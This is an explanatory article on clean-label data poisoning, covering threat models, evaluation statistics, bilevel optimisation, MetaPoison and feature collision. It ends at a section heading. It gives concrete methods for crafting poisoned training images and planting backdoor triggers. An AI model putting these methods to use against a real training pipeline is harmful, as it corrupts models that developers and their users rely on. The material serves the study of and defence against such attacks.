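# Heuristic methods for efficient clean-label poisoning of learned models

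## What clean-label poisoning is and how it is measured

Clean-label poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone slightly alters a few training examples but leaves each with a label that a human would call correct. If the attack works, the trained model makes errors that serve the attacker. Researchers have studied it mainly on image classifiers, which sort photographs into a fixed list of classes. Finding the most damaging alterations would require optimising through the victim's whole training run. This would take so much computation that most attacks instead use a heuristic, an easier calculation with no general guarantee of solving the original problem.

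### Training and poisoning

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Its training data consist of pairs, each made up of an input (a photograph) and a label ("dog"). A loss function assigns every pair a number, large when the network's prediction disagrees with the label and small when it agrees. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. The usual method, gradient descent, computes the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and then takes a short step the opposite way:

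θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the average loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training makes many passes, called epochs, through the whole dataset.

Every training example contributes to the gradient, so anyone who can change examples has some influence on the finished model. Poisoning exploits that influence. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on a system for recognising computer worms.

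Suppose a company trains a classifier on photographs from the web, and an attacker wants it to classify one particular photograph of a bird, the target, as "dog". The attacker takes some ordinary dog photographs, called base examples, and changes their pixels by amounts too small to notice. The altered copies are called poisons. They still show dogs, so whoever labels the collection marks them "dog". The company then trains the classifier on the whole collection. If the attack succeeds, the classifier labels the target as a dog but still classifies almost all other photographs correctly.

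The attacker never alters the bird photograph. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker alters the input to a model that has finished training. Poisoning is therefore possible in some settings where evasion isn't, such as a face recognition system at a staffed security desk, where nobody can tamper with the camera's picture.

### Why correct labels matter

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the term "clean-label" for attacks that need no control over labelling. Earlier work had mostly assumed that attackers had some control over labels, which they lack for many real datasets. Human reviewers may label each example as it appears to them, or the labels may come from an outside process, such as the antivirus products often used to label malware collections. An attacker who needs only correct labels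 can leave poisoned examples on a website and wait for a scraper to collect them. A retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's mail could contribute training data by emailing people inside the organisation that runs the filter.

Opportunities of this kind are common because dataset builders accept data from outsiders, whom ordinary computer security tries to keep out (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*). Large datasets are also hard to check. Open Images, for example, is a public collection of about 9 million images from sources that are often unknown (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*).

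An attacker who controlled the labels could add the bird photograph to the training set with the label "dog". Deep networks can fit almost any training data, so a victim who minimised the training loss on that pair would also do what the attacker wants, as *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) explains. According to NIST, researchers study the poisoning of single targets mostly with clean labels because the problem is so easy when the attacker can change labels. The clean-label rule forbids the mislabelled photograph, which a reviewer could spot, so the attacker has to find correctly labelled dog pictures that have a similar effect on training.

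Data-cleaning methods that search for inconsistent labels also work less well when every label is correct, as *HalluProbe* (2026) notes in its proposal for detecting backdoors in models that handle images and text.

### Three goals

Surveys such as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022) classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer on one or a few chosen inputs, such as the bird photograph, and to work normally on everything else. It usually does. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier of dogs and fish 1,099 times, its accuracy on other test images fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. A company that tested its model on held-out photographs would not notice the attack.

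In backdoor poisoning, the attacker wants the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a picture. After training, the model classifies any bird photograph with the square on it as "dog". The attacker must therefore be able to alter inputs after deployment, but need not choose the target in advance. Clean labels make backdoors harder to plant. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the usual explanation that an example already belonging to the attacker's class contains plenty of evidence for that class besides the trigger, so training does little to associate the class with the trigger. A dog photograph with a coloured square on it, for example, is still recognisable as a dog without the square. The gap between human and machine perception works in the attacker's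 favour, however. Annotators label a picture by what it shows, while a model may pick up faint high-frequency patterns that they cannot see, as *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) observes.

The remaining goal is to lower accuracy on all test data, which the literature calls indiscriminate or availability poisoning. The victim notices the damage quickly through ordinary performance monitoring. Early detection matters less if the "attacker" owns the data and wants to make it worthless to anyone who copies it. Goldblum and colleagues describe work that alters every image in a dataset before release, so that a competitor who scrapes the images cannot train a good model on them.

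### What makes an attack easy or hard

The **poison budget** is the number or share of training examples that the attacker may alter. For targeted attacks, it is typically 1% or less. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 1% is 500 of the 50,000 training images.

The percentage of poisoned training data is a poor measure on its own. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of one attack, Convex Polytope, fell from 100% to 26%, while that of a clean-label backdoor attack rose from about 6% to 92%. Attacks tested at 1% on datasets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

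How much data an outsider could alter is uncertain. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted where the first 100 results came from. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. In a dataset with a thousand classes, such as ImageNet, an attacker who poisoned a tenth of one class would control only 0.01% of the data, far below the poisoning budgets in most papers. However, their sample was small, and they assumed the attacker owned only one website. According to later work cited by NIST, someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

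**Perturbation bound.** Digital images usually store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. A bound of ε = 8/255 means no value may change by more than 8. In symbols, ‖x_p − x_b‖∞ ≤ ε, where x_p is the poison, x_b is the base example, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference at any single position.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines clean-label data as data that would pass manual inspection of the label, and a pixel limit only approximates that. Some early attacks used limits of 16/255 or 25.5/255, or only a penalty on the overall difference between poison and base. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced several of these attacks and found that some of the poisons were not clean. One, made from a photograph of a cat, was no longer recognisable as anything. They used a limit of 8/255, which is common in research on evasion, and every attack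 that had used a looser limit was weaker under it.

**Attacker's knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim's model and training. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives defenders a worst case. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of the network's layers. In Geiping and colleagues' version, the attacker does not know the random starting parameters, the order of the batches, or the random crops and flips that the victim applies to images during training (data augmentation). A black-box attacker knows neither the architecture nor the parameters. In most black-box poisoning, the attacker crafts poisons against their own surrogate model and hopes that the poisons transfer to the victim's.

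Papers use these words inconsistently. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues lists that attack as white-box, but it would be grey-box under NIST's definitions. Cinà and colleagues also ask whether the attacker has the test input beforehand, which papers often leave unstated. A targeted attacker needs that input, since the poisons in the running example fit one photograph of one bird.

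**The victim's training set-up.** All the layers of a network before its final classifier form the feature extractor. It turns a photograph into a list of numbers, the feature representation, from which the last layer reads off a class. Victims use it in different ways:

- *Frozen feature extractor.* The victim takes an extractor that someone has already trained, leaves it fixed, and trains only a new final layer. The extractor is often a public one, so the attacker can download the same file and compute exactly which features each poison will have.
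- *End-to-end fine-tuning.* The victim starts from pretrained parameters and goes on training all of them. The features that the attacker computed can now shift while the model learns from the poisons.
- *From-scratch training.* The victim starts from random parameters. When the attacker crafts the poisons, the victim's features do not yet exist.

The first two are forms of transfer learning, and a fair test of either needs a dataset that wasn't used for pretraining. Several early papers fine-tuned on the same images they had used for pretraining. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead pretrained on CIFAR-100, then trained the final layer on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, 25 of which were poisons.

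### Counting successes

A trial of a targeted attack succeeds if the model trained on the poisoned data gives the target the attacker's chosen label. Geiping and colleagues count only this as success, so if the attacker wanted "dog", a bird classified as "cat" is a failure. The attack success rate is the share of trials that succeed. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. Accuracy on clean inputs must be reported too, because a model that gives every input that label would score 100%. Indiscriminate poisoning is measured by the drop in test accuracy.

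A successful attack is weak evidence that poisoning worked if the model would have made the same mistake anyway. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked 9,000 pairs, each a target image and a desired wrong label, against the predictions of unpoisoned models. In 1,135 of them the clean model already gave the wrong label, and the paper excluded those pairs from that analysis. The proportion is high partly because half of the targets were images that are especially difficult for clean models to classify.

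Each trial needs a newly trained model, since poisons have no effect until someone trains on them. One training run is not enough to judge a set of poisons, because the starting parameters, batch order and data augmentation are all random, and the same poisoned dataset may work in one run and fail in the next. Geiping and colleagues drew ten random cases for each CIFAR-10 experiment, each with its own target, classes and base images. They crafted one poisoned dataset per case and trained eight new networks on it, so each reported percentage comes from 80 training runs. Because ImageNet has over a million images, they trained only one network per case there. Training with a frozen extractor takes much less compute, which allowed Shafahi and colleagues to run more than a thousand trials.

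The cost keeps samples small, and small samples give imprecise rates. If a share p of N independent trials succeeds, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with a hundred trials and about 16 with ten. A rough 95% interval, two standard errors either side, runs from 40% to 60% with a hundred trials and from 18% to 82% with ten. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, three well-known early papers used 30, 50 and 10 trials per experiment. Their own benchmark uses 100, or 25 for its most compute-intensive test. The standard error formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, and with zero successes it would give an error of zero. When there are fewer than five successes or failures, they therefore set the success rate p to ½ in the formula, which gives the largest possible error. A result of 0% from a hundred trials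 is thus reported with a standard error of 5 points.

Training eight networks on the same poisons shows how reliably those poisons work but adds no new targets, so Geiping and colleagues compute their standard errors over the ten cases, not the 80 runs. One of their average success rates is 32.5%, with a standard error of 12.3 points. The choice of cases also matters because success rates vary a good deal between pairs of classes, and some early papers always used the same pair, such as frogs and airplanes.

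An average success rate can hide large differences between attacks. Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks on airplane photographs from CIFAR-10, retraining eight victim models for each. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs. To predict which targets would resist, they trained clean networks from 100 random starting points and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly over all epochs. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the airplanes these networks classified correctly most often, and 93.83% of the time on those they classified correctly least often. For dog photographs, the two groups barely differed at a poisoning budget of 1%, but at 0.1% the rates were 26% and 66%. The ranking did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. Xu and colleagues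 suspect that the models had learned too little from that dataset.

Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluations should report success on the hardest targets. That measure suits an attacker with one fixed target, such as Geiping and colleagues' hypothetical traveller who needs a luggage scanner to pass a particular bag. An attacker who would accept any of a thousand photographs as the target can choose an easy one, so even the average success rate across targets underestimates that attacker's chance of success.

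## Full optimisation and what it costs

### The bilevel problem

For a single target, such as the bird photograph, Geiping and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested problems:

minimise over Δ: L(F(x_t, θ(Δ)), y_adv)

where θ(Δ) minimises over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

F(x, θ) is the output of a network with parameters θ for the input x. The target is x_t, and y_adv is the wrong label the attacker wants the network to give it. The victim has N training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and Δᵢ is the change to the i-th image. The first P images are the poisons. The attacker can change each colour value in them by at most ε, and Δᵢ is zero for all other images.

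The second line is ordinary training with correct labels. The wrong label appears only in the first line, in the term Geiping and colleagues call the adversarial loss. The problem is bilevel because one optimisation is nested inside the other. To evaluate a choice of Δ, the attacker must first train a network on the poisoned data.

### Differentiating through training

Trial and error would not get far, since 500 poisons from CIFAR-10 contain about 1.5 million colour values. A gradient would show how to adjust them all at once. However, the attacker doesn't change the target photograph, so the poisons affect the adversarial loss only through the trained parameters. By the chain rule,

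∇_Δ L_adv = (∂θ/∂Δ)ᵀ ∇_θ L_adv

The factor ∇_θ L_adv takes a single backward pass through the trained network. The difficulty is ∂θ/∂Δ, which describes how each final parameter would move if a pixel of a poison changed. Every training step, θ_{s+1} = θ_s − α∇_θ L_train(θ_s, Δ), uses the poisons and also starts from parameters that the poisons have already shifted. Differentiating the step gives

∂θ_{s+1}/∂Δ = (I − αH_s) ∂θ_s/∂Δ − αM_s

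H_s is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. M_s is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the pixels. I is the identity matrix. The term with M_s is the direct effect of the poisons at step s, and the other term carries forward their effects from all earlier steps.

In practice, software works backwards from the last training step, which lets it carry one vector instead of a huge matrix. This requires the parameters from every step, in reverse order. A CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs in batches of 125 has 80,000 steps, so the simplest approach stores 80,000 copies of the network. After each update of the poisons, the attacker must train and differentiate again, because changing the poisons changes the training run.

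Geiping and colleagues call this direct approach intractable for deep networks. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) has since made it feasible for some deep networks. Its algorithm, REPLAY, saves the state of training at a few points and reruns training from a saved point whenever it needs a state in between. For T steps and a chosen k, it stores about k·log_k(T) states and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times. With T = 65,536 and k = 16, each gradient requires 64 stored states and five training runs. REPLAY must also differentiate through the backward passes of training, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

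Even an exact gradient may be useless for optimisation. When REPLAY was applied to standard training, many of the gradients were infinite and they generally did not help, because the gradient changed too abruptly as the data changed. Engstrom and colleagues obtained useful gradients only after modifying the network, for example by moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its final output tenfold.

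They then poisoned 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and cut test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one percentage point. The same poisons lowered a standard network's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. Methods that use less compute had evidently failed to find much stronger attacks of this kind. However, the attack was not clean-label. The optimiser set the labels as well as the pixels, which could take any valid value, and the goal was to lower overall accuracy. It is an open question how much exact gradients would improve a targeted attack with small perturbations.

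### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

An attacker can ignore the history of training by assuming that it has reached an exact minimum. The gradient of the training loss is zero there, whatever route the parameters took. If the poisons change slightly, the parameters must move so that the gradient stays at zero, which requires H(∂θ/∂Δ) + M = 0. Solving for ∂θ/∂Δ and substituting it into the chain rule gives

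∇_Δ L_adv = −Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ L_adv

with H and M computed only at the final parameters. Early poisoning attacks used this formula on models such as support vector machines and ridge regression. Their training loss is convex, meaning that it has no local minima apart from the global one.

Inverting the Hessian H of a model with p parameters takes on the order of p³ operations and p² memory, as Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. For a network with 450,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, the Hessian has about 200 billion entries.

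Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, arrived at an equivalent formula from robust statistics. An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more, and they used it mainly to trace predictions back to the training examples responsible. The formula requires only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector, which they approximated by multiplying the Hessian H by a series of vectors, without ever forming or inverting H. For a single training example, each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient.

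The theory assumes a strictly convex loss and a model trained to its exact minimum, and deep networks usually satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang found that the estimates could still be informative. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, the predicted effects of removing individual training images had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual effects.

Koh and Liang chose an easier case for their attack. They took Inception v3, a pretrained image classifier, and trained only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 1,800 images. Training one layer on fixed features is logistic regression, which is convex. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and Koh and Liang attacked each of these separately. They made 100 small changes to the chosen training images and retrained the last layer after each change. Altering one training image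 changed the prediction for 57% of the targets, altering two changed it for 77%, and altering ten changed it for all but one. Shafahi and colleagues later reached 100% with one altered image, using a method that needs less computation.

The changes were so small that each poison, rounded to ordinary 8-bit colour values, was identical to its base image. The attack as tested would therefore work only if the victim received unrounded values, which a standard 8-bit image file cannot store. But in the network's feature representation, the poisons moved about as far as the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, and Koh and Liang note that a defender might detect them there. They also expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

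More recently, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to more fully trained networks. In *Infusion*, they use scalable approximations of influence functions to choose small edits to training data. They report that editing 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images could be about as effective as inserting a few explicit examples of the behaviour they wanted. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), the method changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects on transformers and language models faded with longer training. Koh and Liang acknowledge that influence functions depend on the model not changing too much.

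### Back-gradient optimisation

Muñoz-González and colleagues kept the history of training but shortened it. They stopped the surrogate's training early, after 60 to 200 steps in the experiments for which they give a number, and differentiated through those steps. To avoid storing the intermediate parameters, their algorithm recovers them on the way back by undoing each update:

θ_{s−1} = θ_s + α∇_θ L_train(θ_s)

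The original step used the gradient at θ_{s−1}, which is unknown at this point, so the algorithm uses the gradient at θ_s instead, making the reversal approximate. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe gradient descent with a fixed step size as reversible, while Engstrom and colleagues say that plain stochastic gradient descent is not, and that reversing training also causes numerical precision problems.

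The attack worked on small models. In tests on spam filters trained on 100 emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could raise the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. The poisons began as copies of training examples with flipped labels, so these were not clean-label attacks.

Full optimisation largely failed on a deep network. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters on 1,000 images of the handwritten digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisons did not significantly raise its error. In the same set-up, poisons for logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%. The researchers suggested that deep networks might be more resistant to poisoning, but said they had not tested this extensively. Researchers still differentiate through training to attack simpler models, as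 *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) does for regression.

### MetaPoison

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) showed that clean-label poisons could work on deep networks trained from scratch. It found that poisons crafted on a single surrogate network overfit to that network's parameters at that point in training and had little effect on a new network. The victim's starting parameters and batch order are random, so an attacker gains little from solving the bilevel problem perfectly for one run. MetaPoison instead solves it crudely for many runs at once, using a technique from meta-learning, the study of models that learn how to learn.

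Each calculation looks only two training steps ahead:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇_θ L_train(θ₀, Δ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇_θ L_train(θ₁, Δ)

Δ ← Δ − β∇_Δ L_adv(θ₂)

Here β is the step size for the poisons. The gradient in the last line still passes through both training steps ("unrolling" them), but no others.

The attacker repeats this calculation on 24 surrogates at different stages of training and averages the adversarial loss over them. After each update of the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more epoch on clean data. Any surrogate that has finished its training schedule restarts from new random parameters. The procedure takes 60 updates.

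Huang and colleagues tested each part of the design. Looking one step ahead produced clearly worse poisons than looking two steps ahead. Two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve was slightly better. Poisons made with a single surrogate were ineffective, and adding more surrogates helped little beyond about 24. Restarting the surrogates from new parameters raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Varying the surrogates therefore helped far more than looking many steps ahead.

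Even after 60 updates to the poisons, training a surrogate on them for two steps was not enough, on average, to make it misclassify the target. Each training step on the poisons moves the network slightly towards the misclassification, and these changes add up over a full training run. The adversarial loss on the surrogates is therefore an unreliable measure of the attacker's progress. In one test, it stopped falling after about 25 updates, but the poisons kept getting more effective against newly trained victims for up to 200 updates.

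#### Results against new victims

The main experiments used two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes: dog poisons with bird targets, and frog poisons with airplane targets. For each pair, Huang and colleagues attacked ten target images and trained six new networks per target, for a total of 60 victim networks. With 1% of the training set poisoned, between 40% and 90% of victims gave the target the attacker's label, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. For ResNet20, a common small architecture, the rate was 72% with dogs and birds. Success fell most sharply as the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%. Poisons made by feature collision, the leading low-compute method at the time, had a 0% success rate on dogs and birds at every share tested.

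Two details of the set-up favoured the attacker. Besides changing each colour value by up to 8/255, MetaPoison could slightly recolour the whole image, so the total change could exceed that bound. Huang and colleagues also trained the victim models without data augmentation or weight decay (a standard technique that keeps parameters small), and ResNet20 reached only about 80% accuracy on clean images. They tried other training settings on a simpler network, where augmentation and large changes in step size or batch size reduced the success rate only modestly.

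The poisons also worked on architectures other than the one used to craft them. Those crafted on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two networks tested, but those crafted on VGG13, an older design, did much worse on ResNet20. In a black-box test, the researchers uploaded poisoned CIFAR-10 data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training method from customers. They trained 20 models at each of several budgets, and more than 15% of the attacks succeeded at a budget of 0.5%. That could be as few as four successes, so the experiment shows that such an attack is possible but measures its reliability poorly.

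Poisoning was easier when a pretrained network was being fine-tuned. When the attacker knew the pretrained parameters, about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images were enough for a 100% success rate, without recolouring.

MetaPoison optimises the adversarial loss directly, so an attacker can pursue a different goal by changing that loss. In one variant, with a budget of 10%, altered bird photographs caused all 20 victim models to misclassify a different bird photograph. In another, poisons spread over all ten classes caused victim models to give a target bird the attacker's chosen wrong label in 40–50% of cases. Attempts to lower accuracy on all images added only a few percentage points of error.

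### Counting the cost

Huang and colleagues estimated that each poison takes 2 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 5,760 forward and backward passes, which they called similar to the 12,000 reported for feature collision. Crafting 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor.

A count per poison leaves out the clean images, which also take part in the unrolled training steps. In practice, each unrolled step runs through the entire dataset in batches, so it costs about as much as an epoch. Geiping and colleagues, who include all five of MetaPoison's authors, later counted in epochs:

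3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640

The factor of 3 counts two unrolled steps and one update on clean data, and the factor of 2 accounts for the extra work of differentiating through the unrolled steps. The other factors are the 60 updates of the poisons and the 24 surrogates. Pretraining the surrogates to their starting points, which range from 0 to 23 epochs, adds 276 epochs, although the paper gives 253. Either way, making poisons for a single target takes about 8,900 epochs, enough to train about 45 victims for 200 epochs each.

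Running 8,640 epochs of CIFAR-10 means processing 432 million images, whereas counting only the passes over 500 poisons gives 2.9 million. Caching and parallel computing can shorten the running time, but Geiping and colleagues thought the method needed too much computation to be practical for ImageNet. They proposed an alternative that takes roughly as much computation as one epoch of training.

### What counts as a heuristic

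Geiping and colleagues contrast "bilevel approaches" such as MetaPoison with "heuristics", their term for feature collision and its variants. In feature collision, the attacker gives a poison nearly the same feature representation as the target and hopes that the victim's classifier will then treat the two alike. The attacker does not compute the adversarial loss after training when crafting the poison.

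If "heuristic" covers any easier objective used in place of the bilevel one, it includes the method proposed by Geiping and colleagues, which matches the poisons' training gradient to the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label. MetaPoison is a borderline case because it keeps the adversarial loss but replaces a full training run with two steps. The broader sense of "heuristic" is more useful for comparing how much computation attacks need. It also covers all three attacks that *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned datasets, treats as representative of targeted clean-label poisoning: feature collision, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space.

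Heuristics save computation by leaving out one or more of the following:

- *Retraining.* The attacker crafts all the poisons on a network that has finished training and never updates it. This removes most of MetaPoison's cost, but the attacker no longer sees how a network changes as it learns from the poisons.
- *Second-order derivatives.* To differentiate through a training step, software must take the gradient of a gradient. Gradient matching still does this, though only for the poisons and without unrolling any steps. Feature collision compares feature representations, so ordinary first derivatives are enough.
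- *The surrogate model.* Some attacks add a fixed pattern to the training images and use no network at all to design it. The pattern costs almost nothing to make, but the attacker cannot tailor it to what a network has learned.

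## Feature collision

A small change to a photograph can give it almost the same feature representation as a completely different photograph. Sabour, Cao and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016) by changing the colour values of one ImageNet picture by at most 10/255 to bring its features as close as possible to those of another. In tests on 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered picture its original class, and in 95 it gave it the class of the other picture. Sabour and colleagues used these pictures to attack a network that had already been trained. Shafahi and colleagues' Poison Frogs attack puts such pictures into the training set instead.

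### The objective

To attack the bird photograph x_t, the attacker starts from a dog photograph x_b and looks for a poison x_p that solves

x_p = argmin over x: ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

Here f is the feature extractor, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The feature-distance term, ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖², is small when the network represents x and the bird similarly. The input-distance term, ‖x − x_b‖², is small when x still looks like the original dog, so a human reviewer will label it "dog". The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

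The algorithm begins at x = x_b and alternates between two steps:

forward step: x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖²

backward step: x ← (x̂ + λβx_b)/(1 + λβ)

The forward step uses gradient descent with step size λ to change the pixels, while the network stays fixed, so that the picture's features move towards the bird's. The backward step moves the picture a fraction λβ/(1 + λβ) of the way back to the original dog, or about 1% if λβ is 0.01. In a variant with a strict perturbation bound, the attacker drops the input-distance term and, after each forward step, clips every colour value to within ε of the original.

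Each repetition requires one forward and backward pass on a single image. Shafahi and colleagues used up to 1,000 repetitions per poison in their ImageNet experiment and 12,000 on CIFAR-10. At 12,000 repetitions, 500 poisons take six million passes, the same number as 120 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. MetaPoison needs about 8,900 epochs for the same number of poisons.

### Why small changes are enough

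Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of how imperceptible changes can add up. Consider a single linear feature, w·x, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and sums the results. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that every weight is +1 or −1. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then pushes the feature in the same direction, and it moves by

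3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96

In general, the feature moves by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the feature by only about √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7. The attacker's advantage over random noise therefore grows with the number of colour values. Shafahi and colleagues found that higher-resolution base images needed fewer repetitions.

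Real feature extractors are not linear, and the attacker has to match hundreds or thousands of features at once. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account and found that networks were less linear in the directions used for adversarial examples than in random directions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute collisions to the complexity and nonlinearity of f. The worked example shows why a limit on each pixel is a weak limit on the whole image, but it doesn't prove that a collision exists in a deep network. The evidence for that comes from experiments. In Koh and Liang's attack, for instance, the poisons moved far in feature space although their pixels changed by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class centre.

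### How a poison moves the boundary

Suppose the victim keeps the extractor frozen and trains a final layer to separate dogs from birds. The final layer computes a score

s(x) = w·f(x) + c

and answers "dog" if the score is positive. The decision boundary is the set of points in feature space where the score is zero. It lies at right angles to the weight vector w, so it rotates when w changes direction.

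A clean classifier would call the poison a bird, because its features are those of a bird. The poison's label is "dog", however, so it has a large loss. A gradient step on it changes the weights to

w + ηf(x_p)

where η is larger the more wrong the prediction is. This raises the target's score by ηf(x_p)·f(x_t). Since f(x_p) and f(x_t) are almost equal, the increase is nearly the same as the poison's own, η‖f(x_p)‖². The target is not in the training set, but every step that moves the poison towards "dog" moves the target with it.

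According to Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, the attack works if, after training, the poison is on the dog side of the boundary and closer to the target than to the boundary. The target must then be on the dog side too, because no point that close to the poison can be on the other side.

The attack can therefore fail if the victim never learns to classify the poison as a dog, or if the decision boundary passes between the poison and the target. Zhu and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show that closeness does not guarantee success. Two poisons are closer to the target than any other training point is, yet the best linear classifier still labels the target correctly.

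Retraining on the poison resembles adversarial training, a common defence against evasion in which developers add altered images with correct labels to the training set. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the retrained network becomes more robust to dog photographs altered to pass for the target bird, but as a side effect it misclassifies the bird itself.

### One poison against a frozen extractor

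Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on the task that Koh and Liang had used, distinguishing dogs from fish with a frozen InceptionV3 extractor. The training set had 900 photographs of each class. After removing test images that also appeared in the training set, they had 698 dog images and 401 fish images. They used each of these 1,099 images once as the target.

For each target, they made one poison from a test image of the other class and added it to the training set. They stopped adjusting the poison after 1,000 iterations, or once its distance from the target in feature space was below 3, which was the smallest distance between any two training images. They then trained a new final layer from random weights for 100 epochs.

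All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the poisoned classifiers gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test images fell by 0.2% on average and never by more than 0.4%. The decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees from that of a classifier trained on clean data. Most of the rotation happened in the first epoch, so Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the attack might work even if the victim chose poor training settings.

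#### Why this task was easy

The final layer had 2,048 weights, one for each feature, and the victim trained it on only 1,801 examples. Asking for a particular score on each example gives one linear equation:

w·f(xᵢ) + c = sᵢ

There are more unknown weights than equations. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, some choice of weights gives every example exactly the required score, whatever its label. The victim can then fit the poison without misclassifying any clean training images. In the experiments, the training loss fell below 10⁻⁵ and the classifiers labelled every training example correctly.

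The same count helps explain how the boundary could rotate by 23 degrees with so little effect on accuracy. The 1,800 clean images span at most 1,800 of the 2,048 dimensions, so the weights can change in the remaining 248 or more without altering the score of any clean training image. Koh and Liang observed something similar in their attack, which tended to move a training image in a direction where the other images varied little, so that the classifier overfitted in that direction.

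Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning, though they achieved it again on 100 random targets after adding 900 cat photographs as a third class. The final layer then had 6,144 weights for about 2,700 training examples. If a victim had many more examples than weights, the classifier might be unable to fit them all, and could misclassify the poison while classifying the target correctly.

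#### The comparison with influence functions

Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with the 57% that Koh and Liang achieved by altering one training image. Both attacks used the same network and classes, but Koh and Liang changed an existing image, and only by amounts that disappear when pixel values are rounded. Shafahi and colleagues added a new image and, in the main experiment, only penalised its overall difference from the base image.

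They also reached 100% with a strict bound of 2/255, which they describe as consistent with Koh and Liang's experiments. The bound is looser than Koh and Liang's, however, because a change of two whole levels survives rounding. Some of the gap between 57% and 100% may therefore come from the looser bound or from the extra image. Feature collision more clearly saves computation, because it requires no retraining until the poison is finished.

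### When every layer trains

For their end-to-end experiments, Shafahi and colleagues used a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with a test accuracy of 74.5% on CIFAR-10. They started from a network already trained on clean data and trained all its layers for another ten epochs on the same data plus the poisons.

#### Why a single poison fails

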